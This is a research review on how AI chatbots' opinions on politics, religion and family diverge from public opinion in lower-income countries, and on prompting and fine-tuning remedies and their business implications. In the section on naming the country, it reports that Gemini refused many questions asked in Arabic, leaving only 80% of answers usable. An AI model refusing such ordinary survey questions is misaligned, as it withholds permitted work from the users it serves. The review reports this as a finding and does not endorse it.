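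Commercial models showed a similar pattern. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to questions about Chinese politics, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. For questions not about China, the figure was about 50%.

Waight and colleagues compared English with 37 other languages, each with at least 70% of its speakers in one country. They asked two GPT and two Claude models about each country's politics in both languages, and had a model judge which answer was more favourable to those in power. Local-language answers tended to be more favourable where the media were less free. In countries with the freest media, they were about as favourable as the English answers or slightly less so.

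This last result is a correlation, and Waight and colleagues acknowledge that none of their studies is decisive alone. But the Llama experiment shows that the proposed cause can produce the effect. The 37 countries include several lower-income ones, such as India, Nepal, Pakistan and Tajikistan. They do not include Nigeria or Egypt, and South Africa is the only one from Sub-Saharan Africa.

State influence can pull a model towards a government's views and away from the public's, because models learn from published text, which may not represent what people think. Suppose half of a country's people dislike their president, but newspapers print the same praise every day, free to read, and other websites copy it. Censors delete criticism, and many critics stay silent. If 95% of the text about the president is favourable, a model trained on it will tend to give favourable answers.

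On other subjects, state media may reflect what most people think, so training on them could bring a model's answers closer to public opinion. Waight and colleagues did not compare the answers with opinion surveys, so the net effect is unknown. State influence also poorly explains chatbots' liberal answers on homosexuality, since few governments in socially conservative countries promote such views.

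### The same model before and after post-training

Santurkar and colleagues compared nine models with American opinion. The models that had only been pretrained were closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics. This suggests that web text alone does not make models resemble rich, liberal people, since the resemblance would then appear before post-training.

The opinions expressed by OpenAI's models changed considerably after training on human feedback. The pretrained model davinci had an alignment score of 0.801 with the poorest Americans and 0.777 with the richest. For text-davinci-003, which had also learned from human ratings, the scores were 0.692 and 0.708. The later model was further from both groups, but it was closer to the richest than to the poorest. It had also moved towards liberals' views.

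Part of the overall drop came from certainty rather than a change of opinion. Text-davinci-003 usually gave one option a probability above 99%, which lowers the alignment score whenever people disagree. The reversal between rich and poor is better evidence of a change in direction, although the differences are small. The two models are also not a strict before-and-after comparison, because OpenAI built text-davinci-003 on a newer base model. A human-feedback model from AI21 Labs stayed similar to that company's pretrained models, so the shift is not inevitable.

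Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) ran a cleaner test in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*. They compared answers from Llama 2 and Mistral models at different stages of training with public opinion in seven countries, including Nigeria, using 245 questions that surveys had asked in all seven. The table shows, in percentage points, how much closer Llama 2's answers were to American opinion than to opinion in three other countries.

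| Public compared with Americans | After pretraining | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Jordanians | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| Chinese | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigerians | −2.5 | 3.5 |

Every model's answers were closer to those of Nigerians than to those of Americans before post-training, and closer to those of Americans afterwards. The comparison with Germans and Australians hardly changed.

This is the most direct evidence that post-training contributes to the gap with a lower-income public. The models' earlier closeness to that public may be partly an accident, though, because models tend to spread their answers more evenly before post-training. This can make them look close to a divided public whose views they do not reflect. The figures also show relative closeness, so a model could have moved towards Nigerians but further towards Americans.

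### The first step matters most

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. Preference tuning then trains it towards the replies that raters prefer. Two recent studies found that most of the change happens during supervised fine-tuning.

For *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues trained small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models and tested them repeatedly during training with 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion. Training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points in one Llama model. Most of the change came in the first tenth of the training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and replies, it barely became more neutral, and its support for immigration rose by 15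 points.

Preference tuning usually changed the models' positions less, probably because the preferred and rejected replies in common datasets express nearly the same opinions and so teach a model little about immigration. When Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset in which the two replies clearly disagreed, preference tuning did change the models' positions.

Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, tested Llama 3.1 70B at each stage of its training into an assistant called Tulu 3. Each time, the model answered six World Values Survey questions as individual people from twelve countries. Ziaei then divided the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of real respondents' answers, so a ratio of 1 means the two varied equally.

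| Stage | Five WEIRD countries | Seven other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Preference tuning | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Final model | 0.83 | 0.45 |

The seven other countries include Nigeria, Kenya, Bangladesh and Ethiopia. After one step of training, the model underestimated disagreement in those countries much more than in rich Western ones, and the later steps did little to correct this. GPT-4o showed no disagreement at all on a question about wife-beating. It answered "never justifiable" for every person, although Kenyans' average answer was 3.44 out of 10.

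This evidence is limited to simulated answers to six questions. The gap between the two groups of countries was also much smaller for a Qwen model, so its size depends on more than whether a model was post-trained.

The direction of change also varies, with post-training making some models more individualistic and others less so. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared whether models prioritised cultural norms or personal preferences before and after instruction tuning. Llama moved furthest towards personal preferences and Qwen moved slightly the same way, while DeepSeek and Mistral moved towards cultural norms.

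### How a small majority becomes near certainty

Preference tuning can greatly exaggerate a modest majority among raters. Developers often train a reward model, a separate model that learns to score replies as raters would. If 60% of raters prefer reply A to reply B, the odds in favour of A are 1.5 to 1. Combining the usual way of turning ratings into scores with the formula that Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give for the end point of training produces this result:

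New odds of A over B = old odds × 1.5^β

The number β sets how far training may push the model from its original behaviour. Suppose 60% of raters prefer reply A and 40% prefer reply B, and the model was equally likely to give either reply before training. With β at 10, a common setting, the odds of A over B become about 58 to 1, so the model picks A 98% of the time. Real training stops short of this theoretical end point, but the example shows how a chatbot could come to give the same opinion nearly every time, even though its raters were divided.

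Dierking and colleagues then trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism, and trained other copies to favour the opposite side. With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including ones about work and family, subjects the researchers had kept out of the training data.

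The models also became worse at answering from the opposing view when told to. In most of these failures, they could no longer tell which answer matched that view. Post-training that favours one set of values could therefore harm simulated answers as well as default ones. Commercial developers train for many goals and rarely this one-sidedly, so the effect in their chatbots is probably weaker.

### Raters and rules

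The best-known evidence about raters concerns InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. According to Santurkar and colleagues, its raters were mostly young, Southeast Asian or white, and university-educated, and almost none were 65 or older. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback matched the views of liberal, well-educated and well-paid Americans best, and matched those of older people poorly. Santurkar and colleagues warn against concluding that the raters caused this, because OpenAI has not published who rated answers for its commercial models.

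The raters' nationality does not obviously explain the lean. If the Southeast Asian raters had passed on the typical views of their countries, they would probably not have moved the models towards the views of liberal Americans. They may have been more liberal than their compatriots, or they may have followed the company's instructions rather than their own opinions.

Chat models can shift towards American opinion without human raters. Three of the four that Ryan and colleagues tested had learned from GPT-4's judgements instead, and they shifted too. This kind of training can pass one model's preferences to another.

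However, raters' preferences do not always affect the chatbot's answers. Ryan and colleagues tested the reward model behind a chatbot called Starling with 554 questions, such as which country has the best flag. Its ranking of countries correlated closely with Americans' ranking in Gallup polls (0.93 for 2017 and 0.85 for 2023). Yet the chatbot trained with it did not show the same ranking, presumably because such questions rarely came up in training. Raters' views on divorce may likewise matter little if nobody asks them to rate answers about divorce.

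Developers' rules are even harder to study from outside, because companies publish general principles but rarely the detailed instructions they give raters. The clearest example of a rule imposed on developers comes from China, where regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content, as *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* explains. Such a rule could explain why a Chinese model avoids criticising the government, but it would not explain the model's answers about homosexuality.

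A good test of the raters' influence would be to train two copies of a model on the same prompts and under the same rules, with Nigerians rating one copy's answers and Americans rating the other's. Repeating the test with different rules would show whether the raters or the rules mattered more. No one seems to have run such a test with raters in a lower-income country, so claims that chatbots are liberal because of who rates them remain largely guesswork.

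### Does language matter more than the model?

The influence of a developer's country is difficult to separate from that of language. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* gives the example of YandexGPT, a Russian model that supports only Russian and English. Russian text may influence YandexGPT more than it does Claude, which supports many more languages, even if neither developer tried to give its model a political opinion.

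Han and Liu's study avoids part of this problem because each model answered the questions 300 times in each language. Answers grouped by language more than by model, but most questions received similar answers in English and Chinese. The differences came from a minority of questions on which language mattered a good deal.

Answers in simplified Chinese, used in mainland China, were also very close to those in traditional Chinese, used in Taiwan. State media could still be the cause, even though Taiwan has a free press. When Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2 on scripted mainland articles, the effect spread to other languages and was strongest in traditional Chinese, which shares many characters with the simplified form. A model may therefore give a Taiwanese user answers shaped partly by mainland text.

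Language can't explain the whole gap between chatbots and the public, because the four models that Han and Liu tested gave clearly different answers from human respondents in both English and Chinese. The study didn't cover any other languages, and the results could differ for those with far less text, such as Hausa.

### Why models from different countries resemble each other

Haslett and colleagues found that Chinese models are closer to American opinion than to Chinese opinion, so models from different countries evidently share strong influences. One may be web text, since developers in different countries can download the same archives, and much of that text is in English.

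Pretraining also leaves lasting differences between models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Llama-based model scored versions of "freedom" highest and a Gemma-based one scored versions of "love" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same ratings. The difference was present in the pretrained models, and it persisted when the researchers trained new reward models themselves. Both base models are American, so models from the same country can still differ in their values.

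Shared post-training data may do more to make models alike. Bhatia and colleagues found that the American model Llama and the Chinese model Qwen both gave many neutral answers on immigration after training on WildChat. The replies in that dataset came from GPT-3.5, which was known for neutral answers, so its style probably passed to both. This is good evidence that training on another model's replies can make models from different countries more similar.

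The practice is common in openly documented models. Ryan and colleagues report that two of the chat models they studied drew on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. Such data is also mostly in English, which made up 87% of the fine-tuning examples for Tulu 2, an earlier relative of Tulu 3, and 99.9% of those in UltraChat, another popular dataset.

Developers of the leading commercial models do not publish their full training data, so it is unknown how much this explains about those models. A direct test would fine-tune two copies of the same Chinese pretrained model, one on replies by Chinese writers and the other on replies from an American chatbot. If only the second copy moved towards American opinion, copying would be a strong explanation. If both did, the cause would more likely be pretraining or the general idea of what makes a good assistant.

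Chatbots do not have to give similar answers. In The Economist's test, Grok was much more traditional on religion than the other models, although outsiders cannot tell whether xAI's data, raters or rules caused the difference.

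## Prompts, languages and training that narrow the gap

A company in Nigeria can't change how OpenAI or Google trained a chatbot, but it can change the prompt and the language of the question, and it can train some models further. Most tests of these remedies asked chatbots to simulate people's answers, so a remedy that helps a chatbot estimate Nigerian opinion may do little for a customer who asks for advice. On some subjects, such as wife-beating, a closer match would be undesirable.

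### Naming the country

Country prompting adds one sentence to the prompt. Tao and colleagues told three GPT models to respond as an average person born and living in a given country, then asked them the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. GPT-4's average distance from the public fell from 2.53 to 1.52 units, and GPT-3.5's from 2.84 to 1.58. The older GPT-3 improved much less, from 2.39 to 2.11. For Jordan, the country furthest from GPT-4's default answers, the distance fell from 4.24 to 1.52.

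The prompt brought GPT-4 closer to the public in 78.5% of the 107 countries and territories. The published version of the study gives a range of 71% to 81% for the later GPT models. In the remaining places, the prompt had no effect or made the match worse. GPT-4's distance from South Korea grew from 2.23 to 2.58 and its distance from Taiwan from 2.42 to 2.71. GPT-4 moved slightly closer to Georgia, Ukraine and Romania but stayed about 3 units away.

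None of those five is a lower-income country. They belong to the map's Confucian and Orthodox European regions, where people tend to be fairly secular but don't put much weight on self-expression. A model that only roughly separates "traditional" from "modern" countries might well get that combination wrong.

The July 2026 test by Wedgwood and colleagues also found an improvement, but a much smaller one than the 40% drop in GPT-4's distance on the map. Telling the model to answer as if it were from the country reduced the gap by 16% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9% for GPT-5.4, and about 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.

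This doesn't mean that newer models respond less to country prompts. The map covers only ten questions, several on subjects like religion and authority, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Wedgwood and colleagues used 101 questions, and part of the gap they measured was unavoidable. The 40% figure is probably close to the best case.

Naming the country in a prompt may bring a chatbot's answers closer to public opinion on religion but not on trust in institutions. When GPT-5.4 predicted how someone from the country would answer, the gap shrank by 0.187 on religion and science, 0.111 on work and economic fairness, and 0.076 on morality. Qwen3's predictions moved slightly further from public opinion on democracy and on trust. GPT-5.4 also greatly overestimated Indians' trust in institutions and failed to predict that Chinese people's trust is well above the world average.

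Gains also varied by country. Jordan gained the most from predictions by GPT-5.4, Gemini and Qwen3, and Egypt, India and Kenya also ranked high. Britain, Canada and the United States gained the least, and Qwen3's predictions for all three were worse than its plain English answers. This is encouraging for lower-income countries, but some of the gain is easy to get. If a model's default answers are far more secular than Egyptian opinion, almost any shift towards religion, however crude, will bring them closer.

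Asking a model to predict how someone from the country would answer generally worked better than asking it to play that person. This was true in all 13 combinations of country and language for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, in 11 for Qwen3 and in 7 for Claude.

The gap narrows much less when a customer mentions being Kenyan. The mention helped Gemini most, but narrowed its gap by only 0.038. Gemini also gave usable answers to only 80% of questions in this condition, largely because it refused so many in Arabic.

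The company could write a system prompt that makes its assistant pretend to be Nigerian, but few customers would want advice from an AI posing as a fellow Nigerian. The company might do better to have the model estimate Nigerian opinion first and use the estimate as background for its reply. Wedgwood and colleagues did not test this approach, so the company would need to test it itself.

### Asking in the country's language

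Language steering requires a translation and a native speaker to check it. Liu and colleagues took their questions from the survey's official questionnaires, so they only had to translate the instructions. They used GPT-4 for this and checked the results by hand. They chose ten countries where interviewers had used a single language. None of the ten is now lower-income, though Viet Nam was until July 2026. The table shows GPT-5's alignment scores for two of them.

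| What the prompt contained | China | Viet Nam |
|---|---|---|
| English, no country | 0.835 | 0.811 |
| National language, no country | 0.860 | 0.841 |
| English and the country's name | 0.895 | 0.834 |
| National language and the country's name | 0.898 | 0.854 |
| English, the country's name and five worked examples | 0.900 | 0.845 |
| National language, the country's name and five worked examples | 0.904 | 0.871 |

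For China, naming the country in an English prompt produced most of the improvement, and also switching the prompt to Chinese added only 0.003. For Viet Nam, switching to Vietnamese helped more than naming the country, and doing both helped most. Across all eight models and ten countries, prompting in the national language raised the score in over 82% of 240 comparisons.

Prompting in the local language worked less well for Spanish, which many countries share. GPT-5's score rose by 0.001 for Argentina when the prompt switched to Spanish, but fell by 0.001 for Chile and 0.006 for Uruguay. Liu and colleagues suggest that a Spanish prompt may produce the average opinion of Spanish-speaking countries. Arabic probably has the same problem, since an Arabic question about divorce doesn't show whether the user lives in Morocco, Egypt or Libya.

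Other studies found smaller benefits. When Wedgwood and colleagues changed the language without naming a country, the gap widened slightly for GPT-5.4 and Claude, widened by 0.034 for Qwen3, and narrowed by 0.012 for Gemini. Haslett and colleagues found that Chinese prompts brought models only a little closer to Chinese respondents.

*LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) compared the two remedies directly. It asked ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 63 questions in 11 languages. Native speakers corrected the translations. The questions came from the World Values Survey and the Values Survey Module, a questionnaire that researchers mostly use to compare workplace cultures. For each World Values Survey question, the study checked whether the models' answers rose and fell across countries as people's answers did.

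| Prompt | Average correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|
| National language only | 0.23 |
| National language and nationality | 0.38 |
| English and nationality | 0.44 |

When the prompt specified a nationality, writing it in the national language instead of English made the match worse. When the study instead compared each country's whole set of answers with the models' set, the national language matched slightly better than English (0.57 versus 0.55). On both measures, specifying the nationality accounted for most of the improvement.

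The difference from Liu and colleagues' results may come partly from the measures. Their models stated percentages, and the alignment score, unlike correlation, favours answers spread across the options. A model that is less certain in Vietnamese could therefore score higher without having any better information about Viet Nam. The safest conclusion is that prompts should always name the country, and that the benefit of using the local language has to be tested for each language and model.

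The language of a prompt can also have unintended effects on advice. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* reports that models judged the same description of depression as more severe in English than in Chinese, and were more likely in English to recommend that a friend see a therapist. A bilingual user could get different health advice depending on which language they typed in.

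### Why many languages do not add up to many moralities

In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) tested whether GPT-4o mini, when prompted in different languages, expresses something like the range of opinion among their speakers. They asked it 13 questions about what can be justified, ten times per language, in the languages that interviewers had used in each country. Where a country had several languages, they weighted each by its share of the interviews.

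The model's answers varied by language, but not in line with national opinion. They differed less between Western and other countries than survey responses did. On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, the answers stayed near the range typical of WEIRD countries whatever the language. The model condemned almost all acts such as bribery and tax cheating, almost everywhere. On political violence, however, its answers varied more between countries than people's did.

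GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and newer models may do better. Vicario and colleagues also compared only averages. But their prompts never named a country, so their method was close to what real users experience.

Language steering suits Nigeria poorly. Their weights imply that interviewers there used English for 55% of interviews, Hausa for 28%, Yoruba for 14% and Igbo for 3%. (The company should check this in the data file, since GESIS lists only the three Nigerian languages.) If that is right, most Nigerian respondents answered in a language that the model associates mainly with Americans and Britons, so steering by language can't do much for them. The same problem arises in Kenya, where 86% of interviews were in English.

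### Adding worked examples

A worked example is a survey question together with the real percentages of people in the country who chose each answer. Liu and colleagues gave each model five worked examples, on subjects such as how much people trust those they know, and then asked it about a different subject. The model can use the examples to correct its assumptions about the country and to estimate how much opinions there vary.

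Weaker models benefit most from the examples. With English prompts that already named China, the examples raised DeepSeek-V3's score from 0.828 to 0.878 but GPT-5's only from 0.895 to 0.900. Across the eight models, the average gain was 0.024 for China and 0.018 for Viet Nam.

GPT-5's gain is small enough that it could come from copying the example answers. The five examples came from the same survey as the 144 test questions. If all five were also in the test, copying their answers would add about 0.004 to the model's score, nearly all of its gain for China. Copying could not explain DeepSeek-V3's much larger improvement. Future studies that repeat the procedure could rule out copying by keeping the example questions out of the test.

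Even with every remedy in the table, GPT-5 scored 0.871 for Viet Nam, still lower than the 0.883 it scored for Germany with an English prompt and no remedies.

The main drawback of worked examples is that they require survey data from the country. Wave 7 includes Nigeria but not Chad, and examples from 2018 could pull the model's answers towards the opinions of that year. The examples also make every prompt longer, which becomes expensive when a company sends millions of requests.

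If the company already has a survey figure for its question, it can put that figure in the prompt instead of asking the model for an estimate. It should still check how the model uses the figure, since two of the models in Powdthavee and Geiger's climate study gave such a figure too much weight.

### Training on survey answers

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so the company needs either a model with downloadable weights or a provider that sells the service. Zhang and colleagues used a typical procedure on six small open models:

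1. They picked 20 survey respondents from each of 14 countries, including Nigeria, Morocco, Tunisia, Bolivia and Tajikistan.
2. They described each person by country, region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status.
3. They paired each description with 31 survey questions and the person's real answers, which gives at most 8,680 examples.
4. They trained the model on these examples once, so that it became more likely to give each person's answer.
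5. They tested it on 80 other people from each country, with three wordings of every question.

The test scored each model from 0 to 100 on how closely its answers matched those of the real people, with partial credit for near misses. Training raised every model's score, and the gains ranged from 1.7 points for Gemma 2 to 11.9 for Mistral. The computing cost of training on a few thousand short examples is modest. Collecting good survey data costs far more, as does repeating the whole process when a better model comes out.

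The training and test questions covered the same topics, so these gains do not show that the models would do better on new topics. The models could have learned little more than which answers are popular.

### The right average with less disagreement

That seems to be largely what happened. Zhang and colleagues also measured how much answers differed between people from different countries, again on a scale from 0 to 100. Real people scored 37.9, while the models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before training and below 11 afterwards. One version of Gemma 2 scored 0.5, so it gave nearly the same answer whether the prompt described a Nigerian or a New Zealander.

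| | Real people | Models before training | Models after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between countries | 37.9 | 17.5 to 31.2 | 0.5 to 10.6 |
| How often the answer was the most popular one | 50% | 39% to 42% | 46% to 58% |
| Number of options used per question | 3.6 | 2.1 to 2.7 | 1.1 to 1.7 |

Before training, the models already used fewer answer options than people do, and afterwards some used hardly more than one. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 54% of the real respondents chose "trust somewhat", but nearly all the trained models answered "do not trust very much" every time.

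A score based on matching individuals encourages this. If 60% of a group say yes and 40% say no, a model that always answers yes will match 60% of them, while one that answers yes at random 60% of the time will match only 52% on average.

The way a model chooses its words may add to the problem. If it has learned that yes is the more likely answer and always picks the most likely word, it will never answer no, even though it has learned that the 40% who say no exist. Asking a trained model for percentages might recover their view, but Zhang and colleagues tested only individual answers.

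Training worsens the match most for people with less common views. For one Nigerian profile, it lowered the Qwen models' score from 51.5 to 37.6, and the other model families also got worse. The flattening still occurred when Americans and Australians were left out of the training data, so the cause isn't simply that Western answers outweigh the others.

These were small models trained on data from 280 people, and a larger model or sample might keep more of the variety. But the result is a good reason to distrust any claim of success based only on a gain in alignment.

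### Training on local preferences

The company could instead have Nigerians compare pairs of replies and train the model towards the ones they prefer. This suits an assistant better than using survey answers, because people judge the kind of text customers will read. They might prefer a reply that mentions the family's role in a divorce without wanting the chatbot to condemn divorce.

Zhang and colleagues did not test preference training, partly because reliable ratings that reflect a particular culture are hard to collect. Preference training can also flatten opinion by turning a modest majority among raters into near certainty in the model's replies. If most of the raters were Christians from Lagos, Muslims in Kano might find the adapted model no better than the original. The company would need raters from both groups and should keep their disagreements in the data instead of averaging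 them.

Regional training does not guarantee better predictions of regional opinion either. When Wedgwood and colleagues asked models to predict the views of Egyptians, Jordanians and Moroccans, answers from the Arabic model Jais moved slightly further from those publics' views on average, while GPT-5.4's moved closer.

### Stereotypes and merged regions

A model asked to answer as someone of a particular nationality may produce a caricature. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Gemini 1.5 Pro described a Dutch person's ideal job as leading bicycle tours past windmills, tulip fields and cheese factories, and Llama 3.1 began several of its Russian answers with "Comrade". A simulated Nigerian who is always devout and deferential to elders is harder to recognize as a caricature, because each answer sounds plausible by itself.

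*LLMs and Cultural Values* also found the opposite problem, that a persona can change the answers very little. When the models were prompted in English to answer as Indians, their answers across the survey correlated at 0.20 with those of real Indians and at 0.72 with those of Americans. Hindi prompts raised the correlation with Indians to 0.33, still far below the figure for Americans. Wedgwood and colleagues reported more favourable results for India, but they tested newer models and measured how far the answers moved, not how closely they matched those of real Indians.

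Models can also fail to distinguish between countries in the same region. With English prompts for Egypt, the models' answers correlated at 0.67 with those of Iranians and only 0.48 with those of Egyptians. Part of this gap may come from the survey, since interviewers in Egypt did not ask about homosexuality, prostitution, casual sex or sex before marriage, and models tend to do well on questions about sex outside marriage. But the result is also consistent with a model applying one generic picture of a "Muslim country" to all of them.

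Some of the human survey data can lead to the same mistake. The Values Survey Module's published figures combine the Arab countries into one, so a model could match those figures well and still be wrong about both Morocco and Egypt.

### Choosing a remedy and checking it

A company should try the cheapest suitable remedy first and pay for the next one only if the chatbot still fails the check. The check has to use questions that don't appear in the prompt's examples or the training data.

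| Situation | Remedy to try | Check that shows whether it worked |
|---|---|---|
| The company wants to estimate opinion in a country with a recent survey | Name the country and ask for percentages, then add five worked examples if needed | The estimates are closer to the survey than an even spread or a neighbouring country's figures |
| No survey covers the country | Name the country and ask for percentages | New interviews with about 400 people, including people who are offline |
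| Customers write in Hausa, Igbo or Yoruba | Name the country in the system prompt as well as replying in the customer's language | The same question gets similar advice in English and in the customer's language, and native speakers find no mistranslations |
| Several countries share the language, as with Arabic | Name the country in every prompt | The answers for Morocco and Egypt differ on the questions where the two publics differ |
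| The assistant's advice on divorce seems foreign to customers | Describe the users' country, its laws and its range of opinion in the system prompt, and ask for several views | Muslim and Christian readers prefer the new replies without knowing which version they are reading |
| Careful prompts still fail, and the company can collect local ratings | Train an open model on preferences from a mixed group of raters | Both religious groups prefer its replies, and it still presents more than one view |
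| A researcher needs thousands of simulated respondents | Fine-tune an open model on survey answers | The average, the spread and the differences between groups all match those of people left out of the training |
| The gap concerns violence or another serious harm | None | Replies to people at risk are as protective as they were before any other change |

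## What the gap means for companies

Bringing a chatbot's answers closer to Nigerian opinion costs money, which a company gets back only if more people use or pay for the product. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tests whether they would. Indirect evidence suggests that price, language and internet access affect adoption more than the chatbot's values do, though values could matter a good deal in a product designed to give personal advice.

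### Many users and little revenue

Microsoft, which sells AI products, regularly estimates the share of working-age people who use generative AI. The table draws on its reports *Global AI adoption in 2025* and *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026). The data for the latest quarter come from 凤凰网's *微软报告* (2026), a Chinese news story about Microsoft's figures.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap | Ratio |
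|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 points | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 points | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 points | 1.78 |

The gap is widening in percentage points, but the ratio has hardly changed. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) claims that the gap is closing, because some countries in Latin America, Africa and Oceania have climbed its ranking of messages per person. Both claims can be true, since a country can overtake others in the middle of a ranking and still fall further behind the leaders. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that user numbers have grown fastest, in relative terms, in countries that score lower on the Human Development Index (a measure of income, schooling and life expectancy), though fast relative growth is easier from a low base.

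The "Global South" also includes many countries that are not lower-income. In 2025, about 24% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with just under 5% in lower-middle-income countries and less than 1% in low-income ones. These figures count only people who are online, so a lack of internet access can't fully explain the difference in use.

Middle-income countries, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam, accounted for more than 40% of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025, according to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025). Of those four, only India is now lower-income.

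India also shows how little money these users bring in. It accounted for 16% of the world's generative AI app downloads in 2025 but less than 1% of in-app spending, according to Sensor Tower figures in Rediff's *India Saw 16% Of Global GenAI App Downloads In 2025* (2026). In-app spending per download in India was therefore less than a sixteenth of the world average.

One reason is that companies were giving their products away. In November 2025 OpenAI made ChatGPT Go, its cheaper plan, free for a year in India, while Google and Perplexity offered free subscriptions through the phone companies Jio and Airtel. The Mainstream (2026) reports that ChatGPT's Indian revenue fell 33% in November and 32% in December.

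The free year is now ending. Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026) gives the renewal price as ₹399 a month, or between $4 and $5. *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that some subscribers who tried to cancel were offered three months at ₹99 a month. The offer may appear after they give price as their reason and name Gemini as their alternative. OpenAI is also bringing advertising to the free and Go plans in India (IANS, *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers*, 2026). A company that earns so little from each user can't spend much adapting its chatbot to them.

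### Does a mismatch in values cost a company users?

*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) surveyed people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore about using language models in situations where values matter. Most said they would be more willing to do so if the models fitted their culture's values better. However, none of the four countries is lower-income. It is also easy to say yes to an improvement, and people often don't do what they tell a survey they will do.

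People also use chatbots they only partly trust. *Trust in AI among Middle Eastern CS Students* (2026) surveyed 202 computing students in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan. Their trust in AI averaged 3.11 out of 5, yet 98% had used it. Computing students are unusually keen on AI, so usage would be lower among the public.

The United Arab Emirates has the highest rate of AI use in Microsoft's estimates, at 70.1%, and Saudi Arabia rose from 30th to 25th place in one quarter. Both countries are rich and socially conservative, so their use of AI is some evidence that a mismatch in values is not a major obstacle to adoption. The comparison is rough, though, because most people who live in the Emirates are foreigners and may not share Emirati views.

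The reported barriers to AI adoption are mostly practical. In the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, firms name a lack of knowledge and high costs as their main reasons for not using AI. For government services, the main barriers are limited skills, poor connectivity and a lack of support for local languages, especially in poorer countries. The surveys may not have offered "values" as an answer, so its absence is only weak evidence that values don't matter.

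The evidence that language affects chatbot use is stronger than the evidence that values do. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) attributes part of the recent growth in Asia to models' improving ability in Asian languages. eTrade for all's *Who on earth is using generative AI?* reports a strong association between fluency in English and chatbot use. Neither finding separates the effect of language from the effect of values. For example, a Hausa speaker who stops using a chatbot may dislike its clumsy Hausa, its advice about marriage, or both.

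Several experiments come closer to testing cause and effect, but none measures the effect of the opinion gap. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) describes an experiment in ten countries, including India, Nigeria and Egypt. People talked to more or less humanlike chatbots, then decided how many points, from 0 to 100, to entrust to the chatbot in a game with real rewards. Making the chatbot more humanlike did not significantly raise trust across the whole sample. In Brazil, however, people said they trusted the humanlike version more and were more inclined to use it again. The same design can therefore succeed in one country and have no effect in another, but the experiment changed only the chatbot's style, not its opinions.

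A company that chooses the chatbot version its users like most may choose one that encourages them to rely on it too much. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2025) tested four versions of a chatbot with 61 community health workers in rural India. All four gave the same health advice but appealed to social norms in different ways. The workers most liked the version that told a story, but it led them to rely on the chatbot too much. They least liked the version that appealed to authority, although it helped them judge when to trust the advice.

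In *AI as a deliberative partner fosters intercultural empathy for Americans* (2025), a chatbot designed to help people think through an issue increased empathy across cultures among Americans but not among Latin Americans. The study suggests a cultural mismatch as a possible explanation. It did not test whether anyone stopped using the chatbot.

The experiment most relevant to businesses tested how AI suggestions affect writing. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) had 118 people in India and the United States write about subjects connected with their culture, with and without suggestions from an AI model. In their example, someone begins a sentence about a favourite celebrity and the model suggests Sylvester Stallone. An Indian writer thinking of a Bollywood star must then ignore or correct the suggestion.

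The suggestions saved Americans more effort than they saved Indians, so the tool was less useful to Indian customers. They also pushed Indian participants towards Western styles in both what they wrote about and how they wrote it. This is good evidence of a disadvantage to users, though Agarwal and colleagues chose tasks in which culture matters, and the difference might disappear when people write invoices or bug reports. The disadvantage may also be hard for a company to notice, because it will record an accepted suggestion as a success even when the suggestion sounds Western.

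The causal evidence is therefore limited. Culture can change what people get from a chatbot, but none of these experiments shows that people in a lower-income country abandon a chatbot because of its opinions or pay more for one that agrees with them.

### Where a model's values enter the product

The risk depends heavily on what the product does.

| Use | How the model's values enter | Example in Nigeria |
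|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | The reply recommends a course of action | A woman asks whether to leave a husband who has taken a second wife |
| Marketing copy | The text assumes what customers want and how they live | A mortgage advertisement addresses "you and your partner" |
| Customer service | Rarely, except when a rule touches on family or religion | A man asks whether his insurance covers both of his wives |
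| Hiring | The model prefers some ways of describing oneself | An applicant credits her team for her achievements |
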